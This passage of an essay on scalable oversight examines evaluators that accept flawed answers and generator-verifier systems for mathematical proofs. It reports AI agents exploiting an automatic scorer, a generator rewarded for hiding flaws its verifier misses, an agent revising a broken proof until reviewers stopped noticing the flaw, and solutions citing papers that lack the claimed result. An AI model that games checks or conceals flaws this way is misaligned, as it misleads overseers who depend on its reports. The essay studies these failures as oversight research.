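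The more usual fix is to find bad answers that the evaluator accepted and retrain it to reject them. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that better reward models could solve the problem in principle, but that uncertainty about whether this would work in practice was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Retraining the evaluator requires someone who can tell that the accepted answers are bad. With a reliable judge, checking 20 accepted answers would be enough to notice the change in the first two rows of the earlier table, because about seven would be correct before training and only one afterwards. But there may be no such judge for a question that nobody else can answer.

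To study wrongly accepted answers, *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* uses an artificial set-up called sandwiching, in which a weak, flawed overseer supervises a model on a task that a stronger reference overseer can evaluate accurately. Researchers can then see where the flawed overseer's verdicts are wrong. It is still difficult to predict from this what will happen on tasks too hard for any reference overseer.

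The signal for retraining also has to come from outside the pair. In a related scheme, a strong model suggests steps and a weaker one judges them. A commenter on that scheme pointed out that if trainers also reward the weaker model for success at the task, it learns to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and no longer restrains it.

### A score under sustained search

Wen, Qiu and colleagues recently tested a fixed evaluator under heavy search in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The agents could submit predictions to an automatic scorer as often as they liked. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the true answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, while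 two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting existing methods.

The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to exploit and had removed the true labels from the agents' working environment, but some of the agents' high scores still came from methods that bypassed the problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, and when they changed the environment to prevent them, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still exploited the scorer.

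This case differs somewhat from Dai's. The agents deliberately searched for high scores, though no training run rewarded them for it. They could also run code and query the scorer, which gave them more opportunities than a proposer that only writes an argument. But the scorer compared predictions with true answers, so it was more dependable in many respects than a judge of informal arguments would be.

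Some high scores also reflected real progress. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' ideas from chat data, where they considered the scorer harder to exploit, and applied them to mathematics and programming. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise, though they suspected their implementation was partly to blame. On the mathematics and programming data, some methods that exploited accidental patterns had also passed a test on harder or different questions, so they recommend testing ideas on entirely new datasets. The equivalent test for a proposer would use problems with known answers that the evaluator had never scored during training.

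## Generators and verifiers trained together on mathematical proofs

Contest mathematics offers problems of this kind, and experts can grade a written proof after a model has accepted it. Several groups have built systems where one model writes informal proofs and another judges them. They are the closest existing test of the split between proposer and evaluator, although few decompose the judging.

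*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which training improves both the proposer, called a generator, and the evaluator, called a verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues started from the observation that models rewarded only for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious errors. Such a model can't give a generator a useful training signal.

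### Training the verifier

The researchers gathered 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. A complete proof earned 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or omissions earned 0.5, and one with a fatal error or gap earned 0. The verifier then learned to read a problem and a proof, list the flaws it found and give a score, without a reference solution. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier's reward was

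1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward does not depend on the list of flaws. Experts would give the false seven-claim proof about the plane a score of 0. A verifier that also gave it 0, but listed a nonexistent mistake in the school algebra of claim 3, would get the same reward as one that identified the missing eigenvector.

To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give similar grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier now received little or no reward for a correct score supported by an invented flaw. The meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier, so experts might have seen a smaller improvement.

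### Training the generator

The generator trains on the verifier's scores, much as M1 trains on M2's in William_S's procedure. The update rule is related to REINFORCE and compares each proof with others the generator wrote for the same problem.

When the researchers asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same answer, it tended to call its work correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

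reward = 0.76 × verifier's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-score × quality of the self-analysis.

Accuracy is again one minus the distance between two scores, this time the generator's and the verifier's. If the quality is always 1, the generator earns these rewards:

| Proof | Generator scores itself 1 | Generator scores itself 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the verifier gives it 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
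| Fatally flawed, and the verifier gives it 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier gives it 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The generator does better by admitting a flaw that the verifier catches, and it can do better still by finding and fixing the flaw first. But it loses 0.24 if it reports a flaw that the verifier misses. The generator's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know", which is true only of flaws the verifier can find.

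This reward works against informed oversight because it discourages the generator from sharing knowledge that the verifier lacks. Having the verifier read the self-analysis before scoring the proof might avoid some of this problem, but DeepSeek's verifier sees only the proof when scoring it.

### Proofs that the verifier finds hard

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to grade its proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the grading in three steps:

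1. The verifier writes many separate analyses of a new proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier reviews it several times, and the analysis counts only if most of the reviews confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this review, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw passes, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

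These automatic grades then train the next verifier. In the last two rounds of training, they replaced human grades entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgements, but don't give a rate of agreement.

This procedure closely resembles a round of amplification and distillation, except that the slow system gets its advantage from repetition and review, and every copy reads the whole proof.

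Running many copies of the verifier reliably catches a flaw only if each copy has a fair chance of noticing it. Suppose 64 copies read a flawed proof. If each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, at least one will notice it 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has a 1 per cent chance, all 64 will miss it 53 per cent of the time. When they all miss it, the proof enters the training data as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it.

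Each generator starts as a copy of the latest verifier, and from the second round on, each verifier starts from a model that has learned both jobs. If that model has a misconception, the verifier and the generator both start with it.

### Checking without joint training

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, gave the same instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 without training them further. Each model first writes a solution and then tries to improve it, because it usually can't finish an olympiad problem within the reasoning limit for one answer.

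The model then receives new instructions to act as a verifier and not repair anything. It must sort the problems it finds into critical errors and justification gaps. Inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, for example, is a critical error, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1 would give 2 > 3. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier assumes that such a step's conclusion is true and checks the remaining steps, but after a critical error it skips everything that depends on the error. The model can then review these findings and remove mistaken ones before it revises the solution. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes five checks.

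Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with a generator, a verifier and a reviser that runs until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. They found that a model could recognise flaws it had missed while writing a solution if it judged the finished solution separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source proof system that also uses separate agents, because the prover and verifier's reasoning became circular when they shared a context.

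*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes another Google DeepMind system, which works with a mathematician on a longer project. A coordinating agent divides the project among other agents. Several AI reviewers check each finished report, and all must approve it. If a report can't pass, the system marks it as unfinished and warns the mathematician.

Sometimes the agents and reviewers never agree, and the arguments fill up with invented reasoning as the revisions continue. More rarely, an agent that can't fix a flaw keeps revising until the reviewers can no longer detect it. The agent isn't rewarded for this in training, but repeated revision to win approval is enough to find an argument that the reviewers wrongly accept. Zheng and colleagues say that people can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

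### Accepted proofs on contest problems

For its main contest results, DeepSeek's system kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, starting with 64, and wrote 64 analyses of each. It used the reported flaws to write better proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Experts, whom the paper doesn't name, then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
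|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. However, solutions to the 2024 contests had been public for about a year and may have been in the model's training text.

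The fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other four the model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs. This suggests that false acceptances were rare, though there may have been some. Other DeepSeek results are weaker evidence because the system's own verifier graded the proofs. The model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems about as hard as those in China's high-school league, but only DeepSeek's generator had been trained to satisfy this verifier.

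Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO with each of the three models. When MathArena, which evaluates models on mathematics contests, had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best, they scored between 21 and 38 per cent. The pipeline's feedback and revisions therefore seem to help a great deal, though the two methods also use computation differently.

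Huang and Yang concluded from watching their verifier that it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to steps that mathematicians would consider trivial. They did not measure how often it was wrong. MathArena later tested the Gemini version of their pipeline on a contest for university students, where it scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for Gemini alone. This is independent evidence that the pipeline works, but it doesn't measure how often the verifier accepts a flawed proof.

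Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human experts graded these solutions as 98.3 per cent accurate.

### Accepted proofs on open problems

Accepted answers were less reliable on harder material. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60 per cent of them, and just over 82 per cent of those answers were correct.

In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia for a week on 700 problems that an online database listed as open. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed them. Aletheia's verifier approved answers to 212, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these:

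| Mathematicians' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Some of the difference from the olympiad result comes from the model, since the Erdős run used a weaker version of Gemini. But even an equally good verifier would have done worse here, because Aletheia had so few correct answers to accept. It returned nothing on 488 problems. If it had no correct answer to any of those, it approved a flawed answer on 22 per cent of the problems it failed to solve (137 of 625). Now suppose that a generator solves 90 per cent of a set of contest problems, and that a verifier approves all its correct proofs and 22 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is

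0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.22) ≈ 97.6%.

A verifier can therefore look excellent on olympiad problems and still be a poor guide to open ones, where a proposer is usually wrong.

The 50 answers to unintended questions show a different weakness. Suppose someone asks whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers but forgets to exclude zero. Setting every variable to zero may answer the question as written, and a verifier would find no faulty step. Feng and colleagues say the model tends to answer whichever reading is easiest, even when an expert would see that nobody intended it. Formal proofs have a similar problem when the formal statement doesn't match the theorem.

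Nine of the 13 good answers were to problems already solved in the literature, and in five of those cases Aletheia had only found the published solution. Checking all the answers took much longer than producing them. The first screening lasted until 21 December, and most of the mathematicians who did it weren't specialists in the relevant areas. Specialists then examined the remaining candidates.

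Aletheia produced some ideas that the people judging them hadn't had. Three mathematicians had calculated some eigenweights, which are constants in arithmetic geometry, but didn't know how to determine all of them. Aletheia found a method using techniques from a field they didn't know well, and one of them wrote it up as a paper. This gives some support to the claim that people can judge an insight they couldn't produce. But the three had worked on the problem themselves, and the one who wrote the paper also helped lead the Aletheia project. The example doesn't show that someone new to the problem could judge the method in a few minutes.

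First Proof, the project whose problems Sun used, tests models on research questions that already have answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in the first batch, in February 2026, most assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of the ten problems. Experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct. These results are much better than those on the Erdős problems, but the organisers chose problems with known proofs of at most five pages.

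In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves. At least two expert referees graded each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One system impressed the referees with a new approach to one problem, while no system made substantial progress on another. The rules asked for a solution to every problem, so the results don't measure how often a verifier's approval was justified.

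The referees repeatedly found that solutions gave the routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appeal to "standard arguments", and others cited papers that didn't contain the result, although several of the systems tried to check citations. A random check of a few steps would mostly cover routine ones. A decomposed evaluator that covered every claim would reach the hard step, but whoever was assigned that step would have to find the cited paper and understand it well enough to see that the result was missing.

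*QED* reports the best record on research problems. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects, and the researchers observed no false acceptances among the 17. But the sample is so small that even if 16 per cent of such acceptances were wrong in the long run, 17 of them would include no errors about one time in 20. The verifier may also have rejected correct proofs, which this figure doesn't count.

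### A good idea in a rejected proof

Zheng and colleagues present case studies of the AI co-mathematician but don't report how often its accepted reports survive expert review. Its proof of a lemma for the mathematician Semon Rezchikov withstood careful checking. Its proofs of two conjectures for another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, were still under detailed human review when the paper appeared. The system also correctly answered 23 of 48 very hard problems (48 per cent) in an outside test, compared with 19 per cent for the Gemini model it was based on, but that test scored final answers, not proofs.

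In the most interesting case, Marc Lackenby asked the system an open question about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing generators and relations between them, and the question was whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The system wrote a proof, but an AI reviewer found a flaw and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, saw a clever strategy, and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes.

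An evaluator that discarded every rejected proof would have lost this idea. Giving partial credit during training can prevent that, as when DeepSeek scores a proof with small errors at 0.5, but a proof with a serious gap would still get 0. Lackenby recognised the strategy's value because he knew the field, and checking the steps would have required less knowledge.

Proposing and judging also overlapped in this work. The agent in charge was about to finish with a different, less ambitious result when an AI reviewer noticed a method that might prove the conjecture, and the agent changed direction. The reviewer supplied part of the idea and Lackenby supplied the repair, which they couldn't have done by only accepting or rejecting finished proofs.

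### How far these systems split up the judging

The verifiers from DeepSeek and from Huang and Yang read whole solutions, not the small pieces that iterated amplification requires. Aletheia's verifier combines several calls to a Gemini model, but it too judges a complete solution. DeepSeek also trained its verifier on experts' grades of whole proofs. These systems are good evidence that one model can write proofs while another usefully judges them, at least on contest problems. They don't test whether people who each see one claim for 15 minutes could supply the grades.

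These results also provide little evidence about proofs that no expert could grade. Shao and colleagues trained on automatic grades for proofs that people found slow to check, but experts could still assess the final contest answers. Nobody would have known if the verifier had wrongly accepted a proof too hard for the experts to assess.

Some systems from 2026 do split up the verification. Sun's system, which rejected all ten flawed research proofs in his test, labels each step as open, verified or flawed. If a step is too large, the system divides it into smaller ones and judges each separately. It can call a step flawed only if it identifies a specific problem, such as a false statement or an invalid inference. It then checks whether the problem is a real error or just an unstated convention. A step it can neither justify nor refute stays open, and the system eventually rejects the proof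 if it makes no further progress. This recursive splitting resembles a claim tree, but one agent chooses which step to examine next and collects the facts it needs from the rest of the proof, so no context limit prevents it from seeing the whole argument.

Barkallah and colleagues' blocks come closer to such a limit, but their best version still gave a final call access to the full solution.

*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system for the busy beaver problem that divides the work by cases. The problem is to find the longest time that a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, can run before stopping if it has a given number of states. A model writes a Python function that predicts how a machine's tape will change, with separate rules for different cases, such as odd and even exponents. Once the function correctly predicts every recorded change, the same model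 tries to prove each rule separately and, under different instructions, scores each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1.

A person could probably do some of these checks, since following a Turing machine from one step to the next takes patience but little mathematical knowledge. Few arguments divide this easily. The rules already separate the cases, and simulation can eliminate a bad conjecture before anyone has to judge a proof of it, whereas a transit plan has neither advantage.
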